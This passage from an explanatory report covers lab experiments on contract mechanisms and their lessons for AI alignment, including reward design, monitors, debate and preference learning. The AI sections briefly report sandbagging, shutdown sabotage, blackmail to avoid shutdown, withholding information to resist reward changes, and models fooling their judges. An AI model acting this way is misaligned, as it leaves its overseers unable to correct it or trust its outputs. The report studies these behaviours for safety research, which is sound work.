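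Lying also limits the buyer's risk. A buyer who is challenged loses 25 if his report was truthful, but still earns 20 if he lied and accepts the offer that follows. So even a buyer who is certain that the seller will challenge a lie should lie if he thinks there is more than a 25% chance that she will challenge the truth.

Experience may not correct this pessimism, because a buyer who always lies never learns how sellers treat an honest report. In the last five of the ten rounds with accurate signals, 61% of buyers never lied and 17% lied every time. Many honest buyers were pessimistic too. In 73% of cases where buyers told the truth, their predictions implied that they would earn more by lying. The mechanism worked as well as it did partly because some people prefer to be honest, although it was supposed to produce honest reports without relying on that preference.

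When the signals could be wrong, more sellers made false challenges and more of the honest buyers accepted them, as the 2012 argument predicts. Buyers lied roughly as often in further sessions, where signals were wrong only 1% of the time, as they had when the error rate was 5%. But the rise in lying does not cleanly confirm the theory, because in the equilibrium that Aghion, Fehr and colleagues consider most plausible for selfish players, sellers sometimes make false challenges but buyers never lie. To predict more lying, they had to assume that buyers are also willing to pay to punish a seller who challenges them.

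They tested the fear of false challenges by having another 82 people play a version in which sellers could not challenge a report of 70. In the second half of those sessions, the lying rate was 7% with accurate signals and 27% with signals that were wrong 10% of the time. This fear therefore causes much of the lying. But the parties can drop these challenges only in simple cases like this one, where one party's report is enough. A price of v + c − 43, for example, requires truthful reports from both.

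Maskin suggested to the experimenters that talking might be another remedy, because parties who write their own contract can discuss how they will play it, which may reassure them. The Melbourne students played against strangers in a game that somebody else had designed. Aghion and colleagues agreed that the point was important and left it for later experiments.

### Revenge at two cents on the dollar

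Revenge was expensive in the Melbourne game, where a buyer who lied and then refused the offer gave up 45 to make the seller lose 75. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) studied a mechanism with much larger fines, and revenge became the main problem.

In their experiment, the seller first chooses high or low effort. High effort costs her 120 and produces a good worth 260 to the buyer, while low effort costs her 30 and produces one worth 120. The buyer then reports a value between 100 and 300, in steps of 20. The price is 70 plus three quarters of the amount by which his report exceeds 100. If the seller challenges his report, he pays 250 and may buy the good for 5 more than he reported. If he refuses to buy it, she also pays 250.

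Suppose the good is worth 260 and the buyer reports 240. If the seller doesn't challenge the report, the buyer pays 175 instead of 190. If she does, he loses 250 whatever he does next, and he can then buy the good for 245. Refusing to buy would cost him the 15 he would gain from the purchase, and it would cost her 745, because she would pay 250 instead of receiving 495. He will therefore retaliate by refusing if he is willing to spend slightly more than two cents to take a dollar from her. (The threshold was just under four cents in the earlier example with fines of 100 and 200.) According to Aghion and colleagues, estimates from a related mechanism suggest that people will spend between 17 and 46 cents.

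After high effort, buyers told small lies like this one 54% of the time, according to the online appendix by Fehr and colleagues. Sellers challenged only 26% of these lies, and buyers refused the offer after 94% of those challenges. Challenging a report of 240 pays on average only if the buyer will accept the offer at least 57% of the time, so sellers were right to be cautious. Sellers chose high effort in 57% of the rounds. In the second half of the sessions, when either party could opt out of the mechanism, buyers did so 58% of the time.

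Random mistakes can't explain so many refusals, because someone who chooses carelessly between two options should still pick the more profitable one at least half the time. Fehr and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about revenge two weeks before the experiment. After high effort, buyers with above-median scores were 28.5 percentage points more likely to tell a small lie than those with lower scores. The high scorers presumably knew they would refuse the offer if challenged, and expected sellers to be wary of this.

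### Lower fines and better training

Fehr and colleagues then tried several ways to repair the mechanism. In one version they lowered every price by 20, so that the buyer had more to lose from a challenge. In another they also cut the fine from 250 to 80. In a third they kept the original prices and fines, but explained to participants how each choice would affect both sides' earnings and had them play six practice rounds against a computer that always maximised its own earnings.

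| Version | High effort | Small lies | Small lies that sellers challenged | Challenges to small lies after which buyers refused | Buyers opting out later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 54% | 26% | 94% | 58% |
| Lower prices | 75% | 16% | 67% | 80% | 65% |
| Lower prices and a fine of 80 | 79% | 10% | 100% | 56% | 64% |
| Intense training | 78% | 19% | 72% | 55% | 57% |

The middle three columns cover only rounds in which the seller had chosen high effort.

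The lower fine reduced revenge but made a different lie attractive. In 65 of 158 cases, buyers reported the lowest possible value, 100, for a good worth 260. Sellers almost always challenged such reports, as the buyers expected. The buyer still earned 75 after paying a fine of 80 and a price of 105. He would have earned 90 by telling the truth, but would have lost 80 if the seller had challenged his true report and he had refused her offer. Reporting 100 was thus a kind of insurance against a false challenge. Buyers who had turned down a coin toss between winning $12 and losing $10 told this lie much more often than those who had accepted it.

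Training seems to have reduced revenge, at least after high effort, although Fehr and colleagues conclude that it did not. In their high-effort cases, refusals following small lies fell from 94% to 55%. Some of the original refusals may therefore have come from confusion, or from anger at a challenge the buyer had not expected. But training did not make the mechanism worth using. Trained sellers challenged more often, so the parties paid more fines. A pair earned 54.5 on average, compared with the 90 it could have guaranteed itself without the mechanism and the 140 it would have earned if both had played as the theory predicts.

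Erlei and Roß (2014), in *Bounded Rationality as an Essential Ingredient of the Holdup Problem*, tested a mechanism closer to the one Maskin proposed, in which both parties invest and both report. The seller could spend 30 to raise the good's value from 50 to 100, and the buyer could spend 15 to lower its production cost from 30 to 10. The price formula and the challenges followed Maskin's, with 45 in place of 43 and fines of 60 and 120.

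Half of the 80 students at Clausthal University of Technology used this mechanism. The other half traded ownership instead, with the buyer and the seller bidding for each other's firm and only the winner able to invest. In theory the mechanism should produce a surplus of 45 and ownership only 40. But students earned €17.28 on average with the mechanism and €20.74 with ownership. Excluding the participation fee and the tokens that everyone received in each round, that is an average loss of about 14 tokens per pair per round with the mechanism and an average gain of about 31 with ownership. Participants didn't have to work out suitable fines or prices, and each decision in the mechanism was a choice between two options. Unlike Fehr and colleagues, Erlei and Roß reproduce the main features of behaviour with a model of mistakes, in which people usually but not always choose the more profitable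 option.

This comparison is the most awkward for anyone who wants to use the theorem against the property-rights theory of the firm. Ownership did better even though it prevented one of the two investments.

### Designing for people who take revenge

After learning why sellers were afraid to challenge, Fehr and colleagues designed a new mechanism to give them less to fear. The buyer and the seller report the value at the same time. If their reports match, they trade at the corresponding price. If not, the seller immediately pays a fine and then decides whether to challenge the buyer. The buyer can no longer impose a fine on her by refusing the offer after a challenge, because she has already paid it.

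With the same prices and fines of 250, suppose a buyer reports 240 for a good worth 260. If the seller challenges him and he refuses, she loses 425 under the original rules and 175 under the new ones. She therefore gains on average from a challenge if he will accept more than 35% of the time, instead of 57%. Her anger also makes a challenge more likely under the new rules, because his lie has just cost her 250 and a challenge will cost him 250 in return. Even if she is sure that he will refuse, she will challenge him if she is willing to spend 52 cents to take a dollar from him, compared with $1.27 under the original rules.

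The new mechanism worked much better. In the first ten rounds, buyers reported truthfully in 209 of the 277 cases where sellers had chosen high effort. When sellers challenged buyers for reporting too low a value, the buyers refused only 13 times out of 50. In the second half, sellers chose high effort in 366 of 400 rounds, and buyers reported the value of the resulting good truthfully in 338 of 361 cases.

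Under the new mechanism, however, a seller who expects the buyer to report 240 can avoid the fine by reporting 240 too. Fehr and colleagues show that for some combinations of buyer and seller vengefulness, the original mechanism has only truthful equilibria, while the new one also has one in which both parties tell the same lie. They conclude that a mechanism has to suit the psychology of the people who will use it.

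A contract could instead remove every opportunity for revenge by keeping each party's report from affecting what the other receives. But Fehr and colleagues prove that such a contract must have a fixed price, with at most one party free to decide whether to trade. If both the value and the cost can vary, the contract can't let either party decide. It therefore can't reward investments that benefit the other party, like the seller's research and the buyer's input in the earlier example, and any mechanism that does reward them must leave some opportunity for revenge.

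*Getting dynamic implementation to work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) also uses simultaneous reports, in a mechanism with only two stages. In theory, this simultaneous-report mechanism can implement any rule linking outcomes to states when the parties have complete information, and it is robust to slight doubts about the state. It also requires a weaker form of rationality, called initial rationalizability. The parties must start out expecting each other to be rational, but the theory assumes nothing about what they believe after a surprise. This is useful because a surprising challenge caused the problem in the 2012 argument.

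An example with invented rules shows what the parties gain by reporting at the same time. The good is again worth 70 or 20.

1. Both parties report the value. If they agree, they trade at half of it.
2. If they disagree, the buyer pays a fine of 50. He may then buy the good for 60 if he reported 20, or for 30 if he reported 70.
3. Buying supports a report of 70, and refusing supports a report of 20. If the buyer's choice supports the seller's report, she receives his fine. If not, she pays 50 as well.

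Suppose the buyer and seller both know that the good is worth 70. The buyer will buy at either price, so his choice will support a report of 70. If he reports 70, the seller gets 35 by telling the truth and loses 20 by lying. If he reports 20, she gets 110 by telling the truth and 10 by lying. She should therefore tell the truth whatever she expects him to report, and he does best to match her report. The same is true if the good is worth 20.

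Truth-telling is still an equilibrium if each party has a slight doubt. An honest buyer who discovers a disagreement expects the good to be worth 45. If he reported 20, he refuses to pay 60, and if he reported 70, he agrees to pay 30. Either way, his choice matches his report, so the seller can't profit from contradicting him.

Even with these prices, a mechanism in which the buyer reports first would fail. If the seller saw a high signal but then heard him report 20, she would think that he had honestly reported a low signal and that he would refuse to pay 60. She would therefore not challenge the report, and he could exploit this by lying. When both report at once, she has to report her signal before his report can make her doubt it. This is consistent with the general result of 2012, that some slight doubts create a bad equilibrium, because that result allows a good one to exist alongside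 it.

In the laboratory, Chen and colleagues found that a simultaneous-report mechanism led people to tell the truth, both with complete information and with some uncertainty, and to invest efficiently when both parties could invest. It was more efficient and produced more truth-telling than several earlier mechanisms, and participants were willing to use it when they had a choice. Their willingness partly answers Maskin's question of why nobody sells better procedures. People preferred to avoid the mechanisms that theorists had in 2002, and theorists needed two more decades to find one that people would accept.

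Simpler contracts can also help. Aghion and colleagues point to work by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz (2011) on option contracts, which show promise when only one party invests, even if the parties can renegotiate. An option contract has no challenges or fines, so the parties have fewer occasions for revenge than in a message game.

People may not report honestly even when a mechanism has a truthful equilibrium. In an experiment reported in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026), workers reported whether they were experts or beginners, and some misreported strategically under each of the four mechanisms studied. Each worker's skill was private information, so the experiment doesn't test mechanisms in which one party can challenge another's report about something they both know. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) names the lack of a systematic theory of what mechanisms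 can achieve when people behave realistically as one of the field's main unsolved problems.

### What the participants already knew

In the experiments run by Aghion, Fehr and Erlei, each with colleagues, participants knew every value the good could have before they started. The Melbourne students also received a table showing what both sides would earn for every combination of reports, challenges and replies. The experimenters thus supplied the foresight that Maskin and Tirole assume, so nobody faced an unforeseen contingency.

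The failures therefore show that people may play a message game badly even when they know all the payoffs. They aren't evidence that people are bad at forecasting payoffs. They refute the prediction that parties who adopt Moore and Repullo's mechanism, or Maskin's version of it, will tell the truth and invest efficiently. They also support Maskin and Tirole's advice that their critics look to weaker assumptions about rationality.

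The theorem is about rational parties, so students who fear or punish each other don't disprove it. Revenge can be rational if a person values it more than the money it costs. Parties who knew each other's taste for revenge could allow for it in the contract, as Fehr and colleagues did for their participants, but they would then have to forecast each other's anger as well as their payoffs.

The experiments are a bigger problem for the theorem as a guide to practice. In the earlier example, parties who can describe their goods need only ordinary clauses, but parties who can't need a message game to reach the same surplus. People who play message games badly will therefore get less surplus when they can't describe their goods, even if they forecast every payoff correctly.

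We don't know how large that cost is. The experiments did not compare people who could describe the good in advance with people who couldn't, and the better mechanisms might make the difference small. The participants were also mostly students playing for modest sums, whereas a company might have lawyers to explain the game and managers who care more about profit than revenge. To study unforeseen contingencies as well, an experimenter would have to let participants agree on a contract before revealing a value missing from their instructions.

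## From contracts to AI: which premises carry over

Someone who trains an AI system, like someone who orders an invention that doesn't exist yet, has to say what she wants before she knows what will happen. In reinforcement learning, she does this with a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour in training and so defines what it learns to pursue.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018; published 2019) argues that a reward function resembles an incomplete contract. A perfect reward function, like a complete contract, would give the right reward for every action in every state. In practice, designers leave things out. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors "routine,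 predictable, and largely unavoidable." *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need a correct reward for every possible pair of prompt and answer.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the causes of gaps in contracts with causes of faulty rewards:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why reward functions are wrong |
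|---|---|
| The parties can't think of everything | The designer can't either, so the system has side effects she never considered |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Design and engineering are costly |
| Nobody can describe a fact, or prove it to a court | No known technique can teach it to the system |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |
| The parties leave the gap to a court | The designer leaves the gap to a third party |
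| A party gains from vagueness or secrecy | The designer hides information from the system in training, or the system tries to preserve its current reward |

The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When it starts work, a vase stands in its path. The reward function counts only boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract pays by the box and doesn't mention vases would walk around it. She knows she might otherwise have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers say her contract has implied terms.

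Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Maskin and Tirole only for the third row of the table, and they don't discuss the irrelevance theorem. The comparison below with the theorem's premises is therefore this report's, and its conclusions are inferences unless a source is named. The question is whether a designer who can't describe the vase, but knows that the robot might damage something valuable, could do as well as one who can describe it.

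### Do a designer and an AI system meet the premises?

The robot's designer might well be able to forecast her own payoffs. She could know that moving a box is worth 1 to her and that objects in the room are worth up to 500, without listing the objects. Forecasting payoffs is harder for the designer of a system that answers any question or writes any program. But the theorem also requires the designer to know what outcomes could be worth to the other party, here the AI. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that nobody can be sure what a trained system is optimising. They cite a language model that researchers trained to write insecure code, which then also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin.

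*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) assumes that an AI system knows its preferences and abilities from the start and the designer doesn't. In contract terms, the parties have different information when they sign. Kunimoto showed that indescribability can matter in this case if the parties also have different information when they trade.

The irrelevance theorem assumes that both parties learn the state when it occurs. That holds for a broken vase, which anyone can see, but an AI's designer may be unable to tell whether a long program works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired strong AI models with weaker ones that had to judge their answers. In one pair, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of a set of logic puzzles, while its judge could solve only 12.5%.

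With AI, it is also hard to replace a court that can check which actions are feasible. An AI system can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but it can't pass a test that requires an ability it lacks. Bergemann and colleagues build their theory on this asymmetry. In one of their models, the designer tests a system and then decides what to let it do. If more capable systems are also less biased, she does as well as if she knew each system's ability and bias. If more capable systems are more biased, testing doesn't help, and she should give every system the same permissions.

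Penalties are in some ways easier to impose on an AI system than on a company. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that outside penalties, such as damages or a lost reputation, "seem difficult to transpose" to AI. But Bergemann and colleagues note that a designer can make rewards as large as she likes, often without spending money. So limited wealth doesn't restrict her the way it restricted the parties who punished each other by coin toss. And because nobody receives the points a system loses, the parties have no fine to avoid by renegotiating.

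However, a score affects a system's behaviour only if the system is still in training or has learned to pursue high scores. A designer who wrongly marks down a good answer also faces no penalty, whereas a seller who makes a false challenge pays a fine.

Renegotiation also works differently, because the designer can change the system's reward without its consent as long as the system can't resist. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a more strategic system might have to be "bought out", or given a reason to accept a new reward function. A system that expected a change might also withhold information to prevent it. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down.

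The theorem holds only if the parties can commit not to renegotiate, but an AI designer shouldn't want to commit to that, because her power to revise the reward is her main protection against whatever she failed to foresee.

### Systems that learn from scores

Even if all these premises held, training on scores would resemble performance pay, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the designer would still have to describe good performance in advance. Unlike an employer, who saves wages by understating a worker's performance, she saves nothing by giving a low score, so she has less reason to cheat. Her difficulty is finding out how well the system did.

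An AI designer can usually measure only part of what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply a result by Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who explained why schools might pay teachers a fixed salary. If pay depended on test scores, teachers would neglect skills that the tests don't measure, such as creative problem-solving. Similarly, a designer can easily reward a self-driving car for speed but not for letting other drivers merge. She may need to weaken the reward for speed so that the car doesn't learn to neglect courtesy. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses the same theory to explain why AI systems exploit flaws in how they are scored.

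### What the critics would advise a designer

Segal's result suggests that detailed instructions achieve little when there are very many possible tasks and the parties can revise any instruction later. The important choice is who decides when a case comes up. The result carries over only to systems that can refuse to act unless they get something in return, but the question of who decides applies to weaker systems too.

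Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a similar lesson from the theory of ownership, which holds that selling the firm to the agent can be best when contracts are incomplete. For an AI system, the equivalent is a reward based on the results of the whole enterprise. A system that labels photographs for a social network might also earn rewards for the network's size or lose them for bad publicity. Google's software once labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, and a broader reward would probably have penalised that mistake even if nobody had foreseen it.

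Bergemann and colleagues show how the best division of control depends on whom the designer can trust. Suppose the right action is a number between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and a strong AI system can see which. With probability p, the system wants to overshoot by 0.3, and otherwise it is unbiased. A weaker AI monitor can't see the number but knows whether the system is biased. The monitor itself would like an action that is 0.1 too high. The human's loss is the square of the error. Their formulas give these results:

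| What the monitor may do | Human's expected loss | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the system, or replace its action with ½ | 0.09p | Below about 9% |
| Restrict the actions the system may take | 0.0027 + 0.0607p | Between about 9% and 12% |
| Set the system's rewards | 0.01 | Above about 12% |

The human can do better still by having the monitor choose from a carefully designed menu of reward schedules. If the monitor misreports the system's bias, the schedule it picks sometimes leads the system to take an extreme action that the monitor dislikes. The monitor therefore reports the bias truthfully, and the system takes exactly the right action. As in Maskin's mechanism, the threat works without anyone having to carry it out. This works only if the human knows the limits of the monitor's bias and the system responds to rewards exactly as assumed in the model.

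The work on unawareness suggests that a designer should limit the stakes, since fines can fail when a good turns out to be worth far more than anyone imagined. Two companies can't cap what an invention might be worth, but a designer can limit the damage an AI system is able to do by giving it a small budget, or access to a copy of a database instead of the original.

She should also reward the system for raising considerations she has missed, as Pram and Schipper's mechanism does. This helps only if the system has noticed them and she can tell real considerations from invented ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input could be a sign that it shares human goals, since a misaligned system loses more by being overruled. But they add that a clever system could ask only when it expects people to agree with it.

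The theory of costly thinking implies less caution. Unlike the hospital that ordered a records system, a designer who can freely retrain a system has no supplier to fear. She should search for flaws only as hard as the real saving from finding them early justifies, and fix the rest later. But this assumes that she can correct mistakes later and bears all the harm from them herself. If a mistake is irreversible or mostly harms other people, she will have too little reason to think ahead.

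### Debate as a challenge stage

Researchers have built something close to a challenge stage for AI systems, called debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. One AI system defends an answer, another argues against it, and a human or a weaker AI model judges. Training rewards whichever side convinces the judge. Researchers hope that a system will answer honestly if an opponent is likely to expose false answers.

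Debate avoids two of the difficulties above. Both debaters are AI systems, so the designer can penalise either one. If one side's reward is r and the other's is 1 − r, they can't both gain by making a deal.

However, the judge in a debate has a harder job than the court in Maskin's mechanism, because the judge has to work out who is right, while the court only had to see which option the buyer chose.

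Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show how little the judge may need to check. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a long computation. The other, Bob, points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. For about a million steps, this is 23 bits: 20 to find the step that Bob means, and 3 to check it. They also prove that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the amount the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

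The proof assumes that Bob can find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with cases in which he can't. Alice can break a problem into many smaller claims, exactly one of them false, in such a way that neither she nor Bob could feasibly find the false one. Maskin and Tirole's parties don't have this difficulty, because both know the true state. The 2025 paper proposes that Bob estimate how likely each claim is to be true, which doesn't require him to find the false one.

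Experiments have given mixed results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They compared training with and without a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The same model acted as both solver and critic and learned from both roles.

| Training method | Highest share of correct answers on new problems |
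|---|---|
| The judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| The judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| An answer key replaces the judge | 77.3% |

The difference in peak accuracy is small, but debate's more important advantage was that accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This matters because a designer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

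But the critic could also exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on length, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. They fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections.

False challenges are also a problem in debate, but Maskin's remedy, a fine for failed challenges, doesn't carry over. Only the judge decides whether a challenge has failed, so a larger fine wouldn't stop a critic who can fool the judge.

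Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. In three pairs, debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so most of the benefit came from the first critique. Because the study covered only five pairs, these conditions are still only a plausible hypothesis.

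Human judges may gain more from debate than AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between AI models. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either statement, didn't help. When several people judged and their votes were weighted, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

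*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies debaters who use rhetoric designed to exploit human biases. The experimenters kept only debates in which the rhetoric had already swayed an AI judge, so the results concern unusually effective manipulation and don't show how common such manipulation would be.

Debate also depends on honest arguments being easier to make than dishonest ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some support, since models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. But the questions were subjective, and a model that believes something false could argue for it just as persuasively.

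### Filling the gaps with law and social norms

When the worker sees the vase, she asks herself what other people would say if she broke it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose a different solution based on this reasoning. They conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need AI systems that can do the same. Such a system would predict whether a community would condemn an action, and count the condemnation as a loss even if the reward function didn't mention it.

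They think a fixed list of norms is as impossible to write as a complete contract, so they don't want designers to build one in. Breaking the vase might be right if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, but it might be wrong if the vase is also sacred and the injured believe that breaking it would anger the gods. Unlike in Maskin and Tirole's proposal, the designer doesn't need to forecast payoffs or play a message game. Somebody else decides the missing term, much as the court did in the case of the burnt forest.

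The law is one obvious source of missing terms. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe three ways to use it. AI systems could obey legal rules, use lawyers' methods to interpret unclear instructions, or copy legal relationships such as agency, in which the law sometimes requires an agent to ask for clarification before acting. Courts have been filling gaps for centuries, and legislatures keep the rules up to date. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound, not a complete solution. Plenty of bad behaviour is legal, and a system would have to know which country's law applies.

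Hadfield co-wrote that paper, but in *Alignment is social*, a 2025 talk, she said that static documents such as constitutions are insufficient. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she, Hadfield-Menell and a colleague go further, arguing that attempts to encode values, preferences, laws or norms in AI systems "will almost surely fail", because a society's norms keep changing. They call instead for "normative competence", the ability to notice that others are punishing some behaviour, work out which behaviour it is, and adjust.

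*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield also co-wrote, tested language models for this ability. A newcomer had to answer difficult questions and could get help from two other models only if it followed a rule it hadn't been told. The rules were silly, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", so that the newcomer couldn't know them from its training. If it broke the rule, the others replied only "No response." Newcomers with just a memory of earlier rounds mostly failed to learn the rules, even when they ran on a leading model. Adding a component designed to infer norms helped, but the results varied widely with the rule and the model.

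The more successful newcomers also copied habits unrelated to the rule, and kept doing so even when the experimenters penalised them for it. A robot like this might see workers hum while walking around a vase and conclude that it had to hum too.

The experiment may make the task look harder than it usually is. Most norms aren't arbitrary, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about them. Any current model could explain why one shouldn't knock over a vase. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that recent papers dwell on the models' limitations, and that the models are already remarkably good at some kinds of reasoning about norms. The experiment is a better guide to new or local norms, which a model can't learn in training.

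An AI system may also know a norm and not follow it. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that AI systems may override norms they learned in training when the norms get in the way of their goals. Guilt and reputation restrain people, but the paper doesn't rely on AI systems having either. It proposes explicit rules, with sanctions that apply while the system is running. Such rules could stop a system from breaking the vase when it knows it shouldn't. But people have to write the rules, which will have the same gaps as any other contract unless people can add to them as new situations arise.

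## Whether judging outcomes can replace describing situations

A designer who can't describe the vase in advance may still know, when she sees it broken, that the robot has done badly. If the irrelevance theorem applies to her, she may not need to list situations at all, as long as people can judge how good each outcome is. Developers already train AI systems on such judgements. This means they don't have to define a good outcome, but the training is reliable only for situations that resemble the ones people judged.

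### Learning from comparisons

It is usually easier to say which of two outcomes is better than to give either of them a score. Developers therefore collect comparisons. For a language model, the process has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person chooses the better answer.
3. The developers fit a reward model, which is a learned reward function, to many such choices.
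4. They train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The third step requires an assumption about how people's choices depend on rewards. As *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* explains, developers often use a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards for outcomes a and b, the chance that a person prefers a to b is

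e^(r(a)) / (e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(a) − r(b)])).

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the rewards. If the difference is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either outcome. If a's reward is higher by 1, she chooses a 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model reverses this calculation. If people choose a over b 88 times out of 100, a difference of about 2 makes those choices most probable. When there are thousands of different pairs, a computer adjusts the reward model to make the full set of recorded choices as probable as possible.

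Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that judging outcomes can work with a practical amount of human effort. People watched pairs of short clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip. The firm in Tirole's research contract did something similar when it paid for an invention it could recognise but not describe.

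### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons provide less information than the theorem assumes the parties have. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. This is often harmless, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that it can matter in tasks that end when the system succeeds or fails. For example, a robot that loses 1 point for every second it spends in a room should leave at once. If the reward model adds 2 points per second, the robot gains 1 point per second by staying, so it should never leave. Two clips of equal length would each gain the same number of points, so people's choices between them would fit both reward functions equally well.

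The 2022 paper also proves that perfectly consistent choices may not be enough to identify the best behaviour. If everyone always prefers A to B and B to C, their choices between these outcomes don't show whether getting B for certain is better than a coin toss between A and C. The formula measures how much better one outcome is than another by how often people choose the worse one, so it needs some inconsistent choices.

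In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied which reward functions can be distinguished using each kind of data. They noted that several reward functions often fit equally well, even with unlimited data. Whether this ambiguity does harm depends on how the designer uses the learned reward function.

It does harm in the case of the vase. Suppose that the robot's reward is

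w1 × boxes moved + w2 × objects broken,

and that the designer wants to learn w1 and w2 from comparisons. In training, the room is empty and nothing breaks. People choose a run that moves one more box 73% of the time, so w1 is 1. But the second term is zero in every run, so w2 has no effect on any predicted choice. Every value of w2 fits the data equally well, and a million more comparisons in the empty room wouldn't change that.

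Now the robot can either move 10 boxes and break one object or move 8 boxes and break nothing. It will break the object if 10w1 + w2 is greater than 8w1, or equivalently, if w2 is greater than −2w1. With w1 = 1, the choice depends on whether w2 is above or below −2.

| Value of w2 | Reward for 10 boxes and one breakage | Reward for 8 boxes and none | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | Breaks the object |
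| −1 | 9 | 8 | Breaks the object |
| −10 | 0 | 8 | Goes around it |
| −500 | −490 | 8 | Goes around it |

The software will still produce some value for w2. For example, programmers often include a small penalty for large weights, which would set w2 to zero because the data contain no evidence for any other value. The robot would then break anything in its path to save a little time.

Adding this choice to the training comparisons would solve the immediate problem, because people would almost always prefer the 8 boxes and w2 would fall well below −2. But they would do so whether a breakage was as bad as moving 10 fewer boxes or 500 fewer. Even if it were only as bad as 10, the formula predicts that only about one person in 3,000 would choose the breakage. To learn that an object can be worth 500 boxes, the designer would have to ask people to weigh a breakage against hundreds of boxes. Otherwise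 the robot might later break a vase worth 500 boxes to move 50 more.

The designer doesn't need to describe a vase, since a broken lamp might work as well. But her comparisons must include some breakage, so somebody has to think of breakages or come across one. By contrast, the theorem's parties only have to know that they could lose 500.

The reward model must also be able to observe what people care about. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) used comparisons to train a simulated robot to feed a person. The robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe everything that affected the preferences, and only 4% of the time when part of it was hidden. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth and spill the food. The robot could learn the task from the true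 reward even with the same information hidden, so the reward model caused the failure.

### Treating the gap as a gap

A robot could do better if it treated w2 as unknown. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and others proposed inverse reward design as a way to do this. The robot treats the reward function that its designer wrote as evidence of what she wanted in the environments she had in mind. In one example, the designer has thought about grass and dirt, and the robot then comes across lava. Many reward functions would have led to the same good behaviour on grass and dirt but give different rewards for lava. The robot plans for the bad possibilities, so it goes around the lava.

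In the box example, a robot whose estimate of w2 ranged from 0 to −500 would settle for 8 boxes. It would be just as cautious around a doormat, though, because it has no data on doormats either. In a cluttered house, such a robot may hardly move.

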